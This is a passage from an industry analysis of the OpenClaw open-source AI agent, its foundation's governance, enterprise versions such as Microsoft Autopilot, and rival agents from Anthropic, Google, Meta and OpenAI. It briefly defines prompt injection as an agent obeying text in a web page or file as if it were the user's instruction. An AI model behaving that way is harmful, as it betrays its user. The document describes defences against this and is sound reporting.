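These views also suit the companies concerned. MBI Deep Dives' *Nadella's Flip-Flop* points out that Microsoft controls a harness and its customers' data but does not fully own a frontier model, so it can keep the profit only if models become interchangeable. Ojha, in *Satya's Convenient Truth*, makes a similar criticism but accepts Nadella's central point that a frontier model may be smarter than a company and still not know the company.

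Beckett expects closed products to win because he thinks most people don't want to be responsible for their own agent's security. He guessed that open harnesses were about three months ahead of commercial ones in ideas, so in his account closed products win by adopting and polishing what open projects try first.

A platform company can offer an assistant with little setup, but not always cheaply. It saves the cost of finding customers and connecting their data, but it still has to pay to run the agent, which needs a computer to work on and may call the model many times for one task. Google first offered Spark to subscribers on a $100-a-month plan, and Microsoft doubled its top price. Meta gives every American user of Muse a free virtual machine with two processor cores and 8 GB of memory, which Thompson calls a massive infrastructure commitment. Meta can afford this because it is rich, which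 is a separate advantage from already holding people's data.

Holding the data isn't enough either, as Apple's trouble with Siri shows. The data also isn't always exclusive. Thompson observes that agents can now operate ordinary websites, so they can connect to almost every service without the developer's help. Apple says 300,000 apps work with Siri, but their developers had to do extra work to support it. Anyone who can log in to Gmail can, in principle, let OpenClaw use it for them. Payment details are also easy to share. Stripe, a payments company that sponsors Thompson's newsletter, advertises a digital wallet that works with Muse and many other agents.

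The platform's advantage therefore depends heavily on whether its owner can refuse or restrict rival agents. If the owner can't, its assistant is still easier to set up and has a larger audience, but competitors can get much of the same information with the user's permission.

### One assistant across rival platforms

Few people keep everything with one company. The user whose brother asked about the iPad over iMessage might keep the receipt in Gmail, talk to friends on WhatsApp and use Outlook at work. Google's assistant has a built-in advantage only with Gmail. For the rest, Google has to ask for access just as OpenClaw does, and Apple and Meta may be less willing to help a large competitor than to help a non-profit foundation.

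At launch, Gemini Spark could connect to services outside Google such as Canva, OpenTable and Instacart, according to Hildebrandt. People can use these to make a poster, book a table or order groceries, but none of them holds a person's private messages.

Thompson thinks most people will want only one agent, which would be a serious problem for the platform companies because that agent would have to work well with their rivals' services. But he also expects Meta to supply agents to consumers and Microsoft to supply them to employees, in which case most employees would have two. He uses a Claude Code thread to track his projects, an agent called Gecko that he built for his colleagues, and Muse, though he says he is not representative.

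People have also put up with separate apps for years, and Thompson had 689 on his phone. He thinks people did so only because they had no alternative, and that they will stop once an agent can do the job directly. That is plausible for booking a table or finding a recipe, where the user doesn't care which service does the work, but less plausible for work email. An employer that pays Microsoft for permissions and audit records has good reason to keep a personal agent away from its mail, so many office workers will probably have two assistants even if they would prefer one.

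## The case for company products built on an open agent

Microsoft built a workplace agent on OpenClaw's code, so an employer that keeps outside agents away from its mail may still give its staff a product based on OpenClaw. Nvidia packages OpenClaw with its own models and security software, and Tencent and other Chinese companies run it for customers on their servers. These products suggest a middle position, in which everyone shares the core of the agent and companies compete on the hardware, hosting, security and support around it.

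Linux is the usual precedent. Rival companies contribute to this free operating system, and each earns money from something else, such as chips or cloud computing. Red Hat, which IBM owns, sells tested versions of Linux with support contracts. In September 2026, Red Hat described a similar plan for agents under the slogan "bring your own agent". The customer chooses a harness, such as OpenClaw, and Red Hat sells the platform it runs on. The platform runs the models, limits which tools each agent can use based on the agent's identity, and keeps different teams' agents apart on shared machines.

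El Maghraoui's forecast of "hybrid integration" was close to this model of company products built on an open agent. Christensen's law also supports the model. If the harness is free to everyone, the profit should move to a neighbouring part of the product, and most of the companies that support OpenClaw already sell such a part.

### NemoClaw and Nvidia's chips

Nvidia launched NemoClaw in March at GTC, its developer conference. According to the July post on OpenClaw's site introducing its foundation, one command installs OpenClaw, Nvidia's Nemotron open models, and OpenShell, a runtime that restricts what the agent can access. Someone who runs all of this on their own hardware does not have to send their notes to an AI lab.

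The software ties the buyer to Nvidia only loosely. NemoClaw accepts other companies' models, as FitzGerald noted, and Red Hat's engineers also work on OpenShell and are extending it from single computers to company data centres. But Nvidia makes most of its money from chips, and running a model all day on its owner's premises requires good chips. Nvidia gains if the agent, the model and the security software are all free, because customers have more left to spend on hardware. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the GTC audience that every company "needs to have an OpenClaw strategy", which would benefit Nvidia even if it didn't help those companies.

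Four makers of engineering software, Cadence, Siemens, Synopsys and Dassault Systèmes, were building agents on NemoClaw by July. The foundation says these agents cut weeks of chip verification and simulation to hours, but it gives no measurements and has an obvious interest in the claim. The agents suggest that OpenClaw's core is useful in industry, but their work is so different from a personal assistant's that they offer little evidence about who will end up providing personal assistants.

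### Microsoft Scout, later Autopilot

Microsoft's product, Scout, began as a hobby. Omar Shahine, a long-time employee, used OpenClaw to build his family an assistant called Lobster, which had its own Apple ID and email address and handled travel plans and reminders. He started with three agents, each with different access, and had nine after eight weeks. When he showed Lobster to colleagues, he got a new job bringing OpenClaw to Microsoft 365, the company's office software. Microsoft told his story on its Command Line site, along with that of Jakob Werner, who had meanwhile written a desktop agent inspired by OpenClaw, known internally as Clawpilot. Thousands of employees downloaded it within a couple of weeks. Werner joined Shahine's team, and Microsoft announced Scout on 2 June.

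Scout's additions are mostly about accountability. If a meeting is rescheduled, the company needs to know whether the employee or the employee's agent did it. Scout therefore has its own entry in Entra, Microsoft's directory of an organisation's people and programs (Microsoft, 2026). It receives only the credentials its current task requires. Purview, Microsoft's data-protection system, checks what Scout is about to send or write against the company's rules, and a person may have to approve sensitive actions. The credentials and rules are kept outside the container the agent runs in, which Microsoft treats as untrusted. Scout also uses Work IQ, which draws on a company's mail, chats and files to learn how its people work.

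OpenClaw contributes part of the harness, while Microsoft contributes the identity system, the security controls, the office tools and the main interface, Teams. A buyer who left Microsoft could keep the open code but would lose nearly everything that made the agent acceptable at work.

Companies needed other Microsoft services to try Scout. They had to join Frontier, the early-access programme, and distribute Scout through Intune, Microsoft's system for managing office computers. Each user also needed a GitHub Copilot Business or Enterprise licence, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Scout, New Enterprise Autopilot Built on OpenClaw, Announced at Build 2026* (2026). A Reddit user quoted in the article described the Frontier version as essentially OpenClaw on the desktop with a connection to Microsoft's data. That version stopped when the computer was off, while a smaller group of customers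 was testing a cloud version.

Microsoft is contributing a tool back to OpenClaw that checks whether an installation meets the organisation's own security and compliance rules and produces evidence for an auditor. Microsoft kept the identity and access controls in Scout. A company running plain OpenClaw will be able to check whether it meets its own rules, and Microsoft sells one way to fix any failures it finds.

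In September, Microsoft renamed the agent Autopilot. *'A new OS for work'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it now runs in the cloud, with its own memory and workspace, and that Microsoft charges by usage. The article also cites a GeekWire report that Autopilot "grew out of" experiments with OpenClaw. That is weaker than Microsoft's wording in June, when it described Scout as "powered by" OpenClaw. The new wording may only be a journalist's paraphrase, but OpenClaw's licence would let Microsoft gradually replace the open code without telling anyone.

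The buyer also has a narrower choice of models than an OpenClaw user. According to Spataro (2026), in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, employees using Copilot, the wider product that includes Autopilot, can choose models from OpenAI or Anthropic within limits set by their employer, or let Copilot choose. OpenClaw's users can also connect a Chinese model or one running on their own computer.

### Hosted versions in China

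Battelle (2026) wrote in *How Long Will Your Claw Be Open?* that by March "everyone in China, apparently" had taken to "raising lobsters", the local expression for using OpenClaw. Hosted versions from Tencent and other companies suit people who want OpenClaw without maintaining a server. The host installs the program and keeps it running, so scheduled checks continue while the customer's laptop is asleep.

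The customer's memory files, and any passwords the agent needs, are now on another company's disks, so the customer gives up the main thing that distinguished OpenClaw from a commercial assistant. Moving the memory files elsewhere is easy if the host chooses to allow downloads. Tencent also owns WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, and trains its own models. A host that supplies the server, the model and the chat app has rebuilt most of an integrated assistant around an open harness.

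Hosts have a strong reason to look after the shared code, because a single flaw in it could expose all their customers at once. Tencent pays full-time maintainers to work on OpenClaw's security and stability and on ClawHub, the project's directory of skills. It has also set up a direct channel for its security team and the project to share vulnerability reports.

### The forecast about workplaces

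IBM's Chris Hay predicted that security problems would keep workplaces from adopting OpenClaw soon, and he seems to have been right, at least about ordinary offices. Microsoft's setup guide for Scout warned that preview features might never reach general release. Autopilot began reaching Frontier customers only on 17 November, during Microsoft's Ignite conference. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) counted 215 new features at the conference, of which 76 were generally available. Autopilot was among the features that still needed early access, an extra licence or both.

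Companies began experimenting with agents much sooner than they adopted them. Clawpilot spread through Microsoft within weeks, but Microsoft is a software company, and Clawpilot was only inspired by OpenClaw. The engineering firms working with NemoClaw are better evidence against Hay's view, but they were building products, not giving an agent to every employee.

Hay's reason has held up well, since the companies selling these products agree with it. Jacob Andreou, a Microsoft executive, said that the autonomy and flexibility of a good long-running agent also make it "absolutely terrifying to an IT admin". *OpenClaw 2.0 is here* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the project turned towards companies in version 2.0, adding shared sessions, role-based permissions, and better auditing. It also reported that public interest had cooled substantially since March, judging by Google searches.

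In late November, the project's chief architect, Vincent Koc, was still "wooing the enterprise", according to a headline reproduced in ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026). A company that waits for Microsoft to add identity checks and audit records before giving an agent access to its mail is doing roughly what Hay expected.

### OpenAI hires Steinberger

The main objection to the middle position is that the shared core depends on companies with rival products. OpenAI is the most important of them because it employs the person who decides what goes into OpenClaw.

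Steinberger announced on 14 February that he was joining OpenAI. He had talked to several large labs in San Francisco, according to The Decoder's *OpenClaw developer Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI to build AI agents*. Roytburg writes that Steinberger had caught the attention of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Steinberger could presumably have raised money for his own company. "What I want is to change the world, not build a large company," he wrote, and he thought joining OpenAI was the fastest way to do it.

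*OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) reported that he also wanted to build an agent that "even my mum can use", which would require access to the newest models and research and more thought about safety. This is awkward for supporters of open agents, because the person who had done most to show that an outsider could build a useful agent believed he needed a frontier lab to make one for ordinary people. He was explaining why he had accepted a job, so his reasons deserve some skepticism, but they match Thompson's argument that the labs have an advantage in making agents.

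Altman wrote the next day that Steinberger would "drive the next generation of personal agents" and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation with OpenAI's support. He expected Steinberger's work to quickly become core to OpenAI's products. OpenAI gained Steinberger's knowledge of what people wanted from an agent. It did not need to buy the code, which anyone could already use.

Battelle's essay, published five weeks later, included a picture of a smirking lobster captioned "Try me, then you'll buy me". He had argued in 2024 that agents would not work if they were "beholden to the same business models currently driving Big Tech".

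### The OpenClaw Foundation

At first, the project had little to counter OpenAI's influence. The Information reported that the volunteers who ran it struggled to decide whether it should remain an experimental hacker project or become something companies could rely on. Dave Morin, an investor and founder of Offline Ventures, helped Steinberger set up the foundation and discussed the plan in March on This Week in Startups. The episode, *How the OpenClaw foundation bullet-proofed its future* (2026), reassured listeners that Steinberger would keep "directional control".

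The foundation launched publicly in July as a 501(c)(3), the American legal form for a charity. It has no shareholders, cannot distribute profits to insiders and must serve a public purpose, so OpenAI cannot simply buy it as it might buy a start-up. These rules do not determine who runs the foundation, however, and much can change around a charity. OpenAI began as a 501(c)(3) and now has a for-profit company with outside investors.

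With the launch, OpenClaw got its first full-time staff. Morin and Steinberger's post names ten people, six in engineering and four in operations, including Koc as chief architect. The major donors it lists are the University of Michigan, OpenAI, Lobster Computer Company and Offline Holdings, which shares part of its name with Morin's firm. Michigan gave the most, but the post doesn't include amounts, so it is unclear whether the foundation could manage without OpenAI's money. Other companies contribute engineers, software or computing.

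| Supporter | What it contributes | Its own interest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Donations, model use, security software and the Claw Labs team | Sells models and competing agents |
| University of Michigan | The largest donation and a new research institute | Wants to use agents in science and engineering |
| Microsoft | Compliance checks and work on OpenClaw for Windows | Sells Autopilot, Windows and Microsoft 365 |
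| Nvidia | NemoClaw, with its open models and runtime | Sells chips |
| Tencent | Full-time maintainers and vulnerability reports | Sells hosting and owns WeChat |
| Red Hat | Sponsorship and a team that includes a core maintainer | Sells a platform for running agents |

This range of supporters gives OpenClaw some protection against becoming an OpenAI product. Microsoft and Tencent would both lose if that happened, and either could pay engineers to prevent it. The foundation says it wants to be the "Switzerland of AI", where every lab can connect its models. It has set up councils on agent identity, agent profiles, testing and deployment in companies, and it works with more than 30 organisations.

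Steinberger answered the objection on X. "OpenAI hired me, not OpenClaw," he wrote, adding that the foundation was independent, "with sponsors rather than owners".

That is true of every charity, and it leaves open how much power the sponsors have. *How many open source board seats can sponsorship buy?* (Robertson, 2026) counted the seats at nine organisations behind other open-source projects. The PHP Foundation, which supports a programming language, also has sponsors and no owners. Its sponsors hold six of the ten seats and may hold a seventh, which would let them carry a two-thirds vote against the rest of the board. At OpenJS, which looks after JavaScript projects, sponsors hold at least four of eight seats, and every top-tier member gets a director. At six others, no seat depended on payment, and the ninth case was unclear.

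Robertson also found that promises of independence and the rules on board seats usually appear in different documents. OpenClaw's launch post contains the promise but does not list the directors, explain how they get their seats or state whether donors have votes. Morin, who sits on the board, was its first member from outside the project. American charities must name their directors in a public annual tax return, so more of this information should come out in 2027, though donors' names can stay private.

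The launch post is clearer about who makes the decisions: "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones." Steinberger also leads Claw Labs, a team inside OpenAI that works on product improvements the two organisations share. If a feature would help OpenClaw's users leave ChatGPT, Steinberger decides whether to accept it while working for OpenAI, which would lose those customers.

Linux also has a dominant founder. Linus Torvalds still makes the final decision on what enters its core, but his salary comes from the Linux Foundation, which many competing companies fund. OpenClaw could copy that arrangement only if Steinberger left OpenAI or handed the final decision to someone its foundation pays, such as Koc.

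So far, there is little sign that OpenAI has used the project to its own advantage. The setup process in version 2.0, released a month after the foundation's launch, checked for Claude subscriptions as well as ChatGPT ones, and OpenClaw has continued to support models from OpenAI's competitors. But a conflict of interest can also have effects that outsiders would find hard to detect, such as good ideas reaching OpenAI's products first.

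Since July, support for the foundation has visibly changed more than control of it. Red Hat, a founding member, publicised its sponsorship in September, and Koc was still chief architect in late November.

### What the licence protects

OpenClaw uses the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the code as long as they keep the copyright notice. Red Hat says it supports the foundation partly because of a "lingering concern" that a single corporate backer might impose a stricter licence on a popular project or reserve features for paying customers. The foundation has promised to keep the MIT licence. If it broke that promise, the new terms would apply only to later versions, and anyone could keep developing the last MIT-licensed version.

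HashiCorp put its cloud-management program Terraform under a more restrictive licence in 2023, and companies that relied on it paid engineers to continue the open version as OpenTofu. Several large companies could do the same for OpenClaw.

Any group that took over OpenClaw would have a lot to maintain. By 26 August, it had more than 80,000 commits, or recorded changes to its code, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. That is about 290 a day since the project began. Some contributors ran automated systems that submitted hundreds of proposed changes at once. Others copied existing proposals to build a reputation, so maintainers had to judge whom to trust as well as whether the code was good. Forking the repository, or copying it on GitHub, takes one click, so its 81,000 forks don't measure how many groups could take over the project.

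The experienced maintainers work for several employers, which would help. Of the seven people GitHub interviewed, Steinberger works for OpenAI, two work for the foundation, one for Red Hat, and three come from smaller organizations.

The comparison with Linux is weakest on the obligation to share changes. Anyone who distributes a modified Linux kernel has to make the changes available under the same licence. OpenClaw's MIT licence has no such condition, so Microsoft or Tencent can improve the software and keep the improvements to themselves. Steinberger told GitHub that companies do not contribute back by default, and that many are content with "just maintaining a fork and not caring". Microsoft and Tencent do contribute, but they choose what to share. The free version could remain available for years while only the paid versions have the security and convenience that most customers need.

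Google publishes Android's core as open source. Phone makers can use it without permission, but they need Google's agreement to include its app store and other services. Outside China, few have succeeded without them. The open core kept phone makers in business but left Google with most of the control. Microsoft could gain similar control over office agents if employers came to insist on its identity and audit systems.

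The licence also does not give anyone access to a model. When Anthropic restricted the use of Claude subscriptions in outside agents in the spring, the right to copy OpenClaw's code did not help people who had been using their subscriptions that way. A new group that took over the code would have to replace the model use OpenAI gives the project, and its users would still depend on the labs' terms.

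A change in OpenClaw's direction is a smaller risk for individuals than for companies. Individuals can move their notes to a smaller program such as NanoClaw, or keep their current version for a while, although it would stop receiving security fixes. A bank that had built its approvals and audits around OpenClaw would need engineers to keep the software safe, and would probably pay Red Hat or Microsoft to provide them.

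## How rival companies' agents changed after OpenClaw

Microsoft and Nvidia used OpenClaw's code. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI built their own agents, and by the end of September 2026 all four had one that kept working after its user closed the laptop. Journalists often described these products as responses to OpenClaw, but some of the features are older than OpenClaw, and the companies had other reasons to build them.

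### Agents before OpenClaw became famous

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It had a virtual computer in OpenAI's cloud, with a browser and a command line, and it could read a connected Gmail account. It asked for permission before taking a step with real consequences, such as a purchase, and users could set a finished task to repeat every week. In September 2025, OpenAI added Pulse, which did research overnight and presented the results in the morning, even if the user hadn't asked for any.

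Manus, an agent from a start-up with Chinese founders, appeared in March 2025. It worked through long tasks on a cloud computer while the user did something else, and it ran on other companies' models, including Claude. Agents whose makers had not trained the main model therefore existed before 2026, although Manus was a closed product that ran on its maker's servers. Meta announced at the end of December 2025 that it was buying the company, about a month before OpenClaw became famous.

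Meta had wanted a product like this for years. In April 2023, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that he wanted to bring AI agents to billions of people (Robison, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg denied the ‘narrative’ that he’s ditching the metaverse*). On 28 January 2026, two days before OpenClaw got its final name, he again named "personal superintelligence" as the goal and spoke of AI that understands a person's history, interests and relationships (Fortune, 2026).

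Anthropic also had several of the pieces. Its *Release notes* (2026) show that Claude had skills and a memory of past chats by October 2025. On 24 November, the day Steinberger's project began, Anthropic let subscribers to its Max plan schedule recurring tasks in Claude's browser extension. On 12 January 2026, it released Claude Cowork to Max subscribers with a Mac. Cowork brought Claude Code's abilities to the ordinary desktop app and ran on the user's Mac in a virtual machine, a sealed-off computer simulated in software. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic warned users about prompt injection, in which an agent obeys text in a web page or file as if it were its user's instruction, and advised them to limit the agent to trusted sites.

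Steinberger's agent already existed by then, but few people had heard of it. Rivals had already shipped memory, skills, scheduled tasks and cloud computers, so its popularity can't explain those features. Even the chat channel already existed in Poke, an assistant that people had been able to text since September 2025. OpenClaw combined these features in one free program that stayed on, answered in whichever chat app its owner already used, and could do nearly anything on the owner's computer.

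### Claude, February to October

Anthropic's first addition after OpenClaw's rise was Remote Control, released on 24 February. It let a programmer send instructions from a phone to Claude Code running on a computer elsewhere. Willison (2026), in *Claude Code Remote Control*, found it "a little bit janky". He got a server error when he asked it to play an Olivia Rodrigo song, and he had to approve every new action. He noted that controlling a personal device by phone was one of OpenClaw's big selling points, and that Claude Code still lacked the other "killer feature" of claws, running tasks on a schedule. He added a correction the same day because Anthropic had just announced scheduled tasks for Cowork.

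Dispatch, released on 17 March, gave Cowork users one continuous conversation that they could open on a phone or a desktop, so they could assign a job on the train and find it finished on their computer at home. Six days later, Anthropic let Claude operate the computer through its screen. Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026) explains that Claude first looks for a connector, a direct link to a service such as Slack or Google Calendar. If there isn't one, it moves the mouse and types. For the dentist appointment, it could change the calendar through the connector and then click through the clinic's booking page. Claude asks before it uses a new application, and Anthropic scans the model's internal activity for signs of prompt injection. At first, all of this worked only while the computer was awake.

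Claude Code also gained channels, which carry messages from Telegram, Discord and iMessage into a session on the user's machine and carry the replies back. Anthropic says messages arrive only while the session is open, so users who want an agent that is always available have to keep a session running in the background. Channels were close to an official version of Steinberger's prototype, but for chat apps other than WhatsApp.

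By late March, The Information judged that Claude's agents had many of the features that had made OpenClaw a sensation. It also found Claude easier to install, because OpenClaw users had to type commands in a terminal.

From 7 July, Cowork could run on Anthropic's servers instead of the user's computer, so scheduled tasks no longer needed any device to be on. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* describes a briefing scheduled for 6 a.m. on Monday. Claude reads the relevant emails, writes the document and leaves a follow-up message unsent for the user to review. If Claude needs a decision, it sends a question to the user's phone. More than 90% of Cowork's use was for something other than software development, which suggests that it had attracted customers who were not programmers.

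On 6 October, Anthropic stopped letting individual subscribers run new Cowork tasks on their own computers. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* explains that all new tasks on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans run in the cloud and that no setting changes this. The user's folders stay on the computer, and Claude can fetch files from connected folders only while the desktop app is open. People who want to run new tasks on their own machine have to use Claude Code, and they can download their Cowork data to take it there.

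Cowork runs only on Claude models. It works with the browser, Microsoft 365 and other connected services. Since July, it has been able to send email and change calendar events in Microsoft 365 if an administrator allows it. By November, it was available on every paid plan but not the free one. In July, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork* listed a team seat at $20 a month. On 21 October, Anthropic also opened a research preview of Claude Duet, which it described as an app in which Claude "works as a proactive agent".

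### Gemini Spark

Google announced Gemini Spark on 19 May at its developer conference. It runs in Google's cloud and uses the Gemini 3.5 model and Google's own harness, Antigravity. In *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026), Google suggests having it check every credit card statement for new subscription fees, or collect deadlines from a school's emails and send both parents a daily summary. In a demonstration that Gizmodo (2026) described, Spark listed who was coming to a block party and what each guest was bringing, and updated the list when another reply reached the host's inbox.

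People can give Spark tasks in Google's apps or by emailing a dedicated Gmail address, according to The Next Web's *Gemini Spark, a 24/7 agentic assistant you can email like a colleague* (2026). Google also planned to let users text it. Users choose which apps Spark can connect to, and Google designed it to ask before "high-stakes actions" such as spending money or sending email.

Spark began with Google's own services and added other companies' services over the summer. Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026) records that from 29 June users could connect any service with a Model Context Protocol server. Canva, Instacart and OpenTable followed on 1 July, then Dropbox and Zillow. From 14 July, users could have the Gemini app act on their Mac from another device, much as Dispatch had allowed since March.

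At launch, Spark required an Ultra subscription in the United States. By mid-July, Google was extending it to American subscribers on the cheaper Pro plan and to Ultra subscribers wherever the Gemini app was available, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria.

### Muse

Meta's Muse, announced on 8 September, was the first of these agents with a free version. It runs on Meta's Muse Spark model, and each user gets a separate virtual machine in Meta's cloud. People talk to it in its own app or in WhatsApp. Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, lists connections to Instagram, Facebook, Gmail, Spotify, Ticketmaster, Shopify and OpenTable. In an example from Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the agent turns a recipe video the user saved on Instagram into a shopping list,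 and recalls which friends have dietary restrictions before it sends dinner invitations.

A second program, Sentinel, runs on the same virtual machine and allows, blocks or asks the user to approve each action that needs the internet. Emails and purchases need approval by default. Meta's executives told Axios (*Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026) that people who have to approve every small step start approving without looking, so Muse can do low-risk tasks that the user has already authorised. Permissions can cover a single service or transaction, or last for a limited time.

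Muse makes suggestions without being asked and keeps a memory, though users can tell it to forget particular things. Meta may train its models on people's conversations with Muse unless they opt out. Meta says it keeps those conversations away from its advertising systems, but Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* that this is a policy, not something built into the system. Meta promised that by the end of the year it would release a version that encrypts the whole virtual machine with a key only the user holds.

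Muse launched in the United States, for adults only. Heavy users can pay $20 or $100 a month for more capacity.

### dots

OpenAI announced its agents, called dots, on 29 September. According to Fried (2026), in *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse*, each dot runs on the GPT-6 Astra model, has a cloud computer, and can work in connected apps and in OpenAI's own Codex and ChatGPT Work. The user gives a dot a goal and limits what it may do alone. The dot then works in the background and contacts the user when it needs attention.

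Unlike Meta, OpenAI started with its best-paying customers. Dots were available on the $200-a-month Pro plan and on the Business and Enterprise plans, with one dot per user. Fried's report doesn't mention any outside chat app or describe how a dot remembers its user.

Apple's new Siri reaches far more people than dots do, but Fried judged that it was not really an agent yet.

### Which features spread

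The table compares the products as their makers or reporters had described them by November 2026. The details for Spark date from July, and most of those for Muse and dots date from their launches.

| | OpenClaw | Claude Cowork | Gemini Spark | Muse | dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | If the user's computer or server is | Yes, since July | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reachable by chat | WhatsApp, Telegram, iMessage and others | Claude's own apps | Google's apps and email | Muse app and WhatsApp | No outside app reported |
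| Lasting memory | Text files the user can edit | Yes, as topics the user can edit | Draws on the user's Google data | Yes, and can forget on request | Not described |
| Acts unasked | Yes, with a regular check | On schedules the user sets | On schedules and triggers the user sets | Yes, with suggestions | Continues work on a goal the user set |
| Choice of model | Models from many companies | Claude only | Gemini only | Muse Spark only | GPT-6 Astra |
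| User-held data | Yes, though rented models see what they process | Connected folders only | No | No, but encryption promised | No, it works on OpenAI's cloud |

Running all day is the only feature that every rival adopted in full. OpenClaw has a weakness here because its users have to supply the computer. The big companies already own data centres, so once they decided to offer an always-on agent, they could make it more convenient than OpenClaw.

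Rival companies added chat access more selectively, because each favoured channels it controls. Users can reach Muse in Meta's WhatsApp, send Spark tasks through Google's Gmail, and use Claude Cowork in Anthropic's own app. Claude Code's channels are the main exception, but they are for people comfortable with a programmer's tool. OpenClaw, which sells no chat apps, lets the agent's owner choose from a long list of them.

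None of the four companies followed OpenClaw in letting users choose the model, and none gains anything by helping a customer run its agent on a competitor's model. They didn't let users keep their own data either, and Cowork moved in the opposite direction in October. The encrypted version of Muse would come closest, since Meta would store the data without being able to read it, but users could still run Muse only on Meta's machines.

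Rivals therefore adopted much of what OpenClaw does, but not how it is put together. This counts against the hope that OpenClaw's popularity would force large companies to open their own products, though not against El Maghraoui's claim that an open agent can work. It turned out that a lab could build Karpathy's "layer" on top of its own model in a few months.

### Did Anthropic copy OpenClaw and then lock it out?

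In April, Steinberger accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its closed harness and then locking out open source. Anthropic had decided to stop covering OpenClaw under its flat-rate subscriptions from 4 April. Heise's *Anthropic is removing OpenClaw from its Claude subscriptions* reported that he and Dave Morin had tried to talk Anthropic out of it. By then, Steinberger worked for OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic.

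He was right about the order of events. Remote Control, scheduled tasks in Cowork, Dispatch and screen control were all released between 24 February and 23 March, and by 27 March Hugging Face was advising users on how to deal with the new limits.

There is also some evidence for the copying. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic eyes its own version of OpenClaw*, asked Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, whether customers wanted the company to make its own OpenClaw. Smith said they did, and mentioned features people had found useful, such as directing a group of agents on a desktop from a phone, a reference to Dispatch. He was describing demand and didn't say that his engineers had worked from OpenClaw. But Anthropic heard customers ask for such a product and released its main features within weeks, so it had at least taken note of OpenClaw.

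The charge of copying is weaker for scheduling and memory, which Claude had in some form before OpenClaw was well known. OpenClaw also borrowed from Anthropic. Its skills use the SKILL.md format, which Anthropic introduced in October 2025 and made an open standard that December. Neither side's borrowing was improper, because Anthropic published its standard for others to use and OpenClaw's licence lets anyone copy even its code.

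The accusation therefore depends on why Anthropic restricted access. In an email to customers, quoted in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026), the company explained, "These tools put an outsized strain on our systems." Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said that the subscriptions had never been designed for outside tools and that demand had risen sharply.

Heise's video team tested OpenClaw with Claude Opus in January and used $109.55 worth of tokens in one day. At that rate, a month would cost about $3,300, while Anthropic's top subscription cost $200. The Next Web (2026) put the cost of a full day of autonomous work much higher, at $1,000 to $5,000, but even Heise's figure explains why a company would object to a flat rate.

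Cherny also said, in a statement quoted by The Next Web, that Anthropic was "prioritising our customers using our products". He thereby conceded part of Steinberger's point, because Anthropic put its own agent first when capacity was limited. But users could still run OpenClaw on any Claude model if they paid for what they used, as Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) explained. In May, Anthropic brought outside agents back to its paid plans with a separate monthly credit, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026).

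Anthropic probably copied some features, and it made its own agent cheaper to use than OpenClaw. Nothing public shows that it was planning the pricing when it added those features. A company short of computing capacity would have had reason to set the same pricing even if Cowork had not existed.

### How much OpenClaw caused

The evidence is best for Meta. On an earnings call on 29 April, an analyst asked Zuckerberg how OpenClaw and similar products were changing his plans. He said they gave "a very exciting glimpse" of what should be possible but were still rough (Meta, 2026). He thought perhaps a few million people could install one and configure it in a terminal, and he wanted a version for billions that was "a lot more polished and dialed and easy". Earlier on the call, he had said there weren't many agents he would want to give to his mother. Steinberger had given much the same reason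 for joining OpenAI.

Citing people familiar with the work, The Information reported in early May that Meta was training an "OpenClaw-inspired" agent, internally called Hatch, on imitations of websites such as DoorDash and Outlook. The comparison with OpenClaw may be the reporter's own. Gizmodo reported that Meta had tried to buy OpenClaw, and that Steinberger said Zuckerberg was briefly obsessed with it. According to an internal memo that The Next Web (2026) described in August, the agent would have its own computer, keep running when the app was closed, and connect to email, Instagram and OpenTable. All of that is true of Muse, so Hatch was very probably Muse under an earlier name. The Information reported in June that Meta was considering charging up to $200 a month, but the price later changed.

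Meta had the idea for such an agent before OpenClaw existed. Zuckerberg told the same analyst that delivering "something like that" had been his AI lab's main aim since he set it up in the summer of 2025, and the purchase of Manus supports his account. Meta probably learned from OpenClaw what the product should feel like and which parts of it ordinary people would find too difficult.

The best evidence that OpenClaw influenced Anthropic is Smith's remark about customers. D3 at Harvard goes further and presents Anthropic's Dispatch as the standout among the business products that OpenClaw inspired, but it gives no evidence from Anthropic. Anthropic's announcement of Dispatch doesn't mention OpenClaw.

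The evidence that OpenClaw influenced Google is weaker still. Gizmodo wrote that OpenClaw had started a "craze" for personal agents and that the major companies were now joining in with closed products, including Google's Spark, but this is a reporter's account of a trend. Google's announcement describes Spark as the next step for the Gemini app, and Google could have developed it without OpenClaw.

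OpenClaw's influence is hardest to judge at OpenAI. Dots came out seven months after the company hired Steinberger, but Fried's account of the launch mentions neither him nor OpenClaw, and describes dots as an answer to Muse. Muse had been public for only three weeks, so it may have affected the timing or the sales pitch but can hardly have prompted the product. Dots also resemble ChatGPT agent, which already had a cloud computer and connected apps in July 2025. Hiring Steinberger shows that OpenAI valued what he had learned, but it is not publicly known how much of it went into dots.

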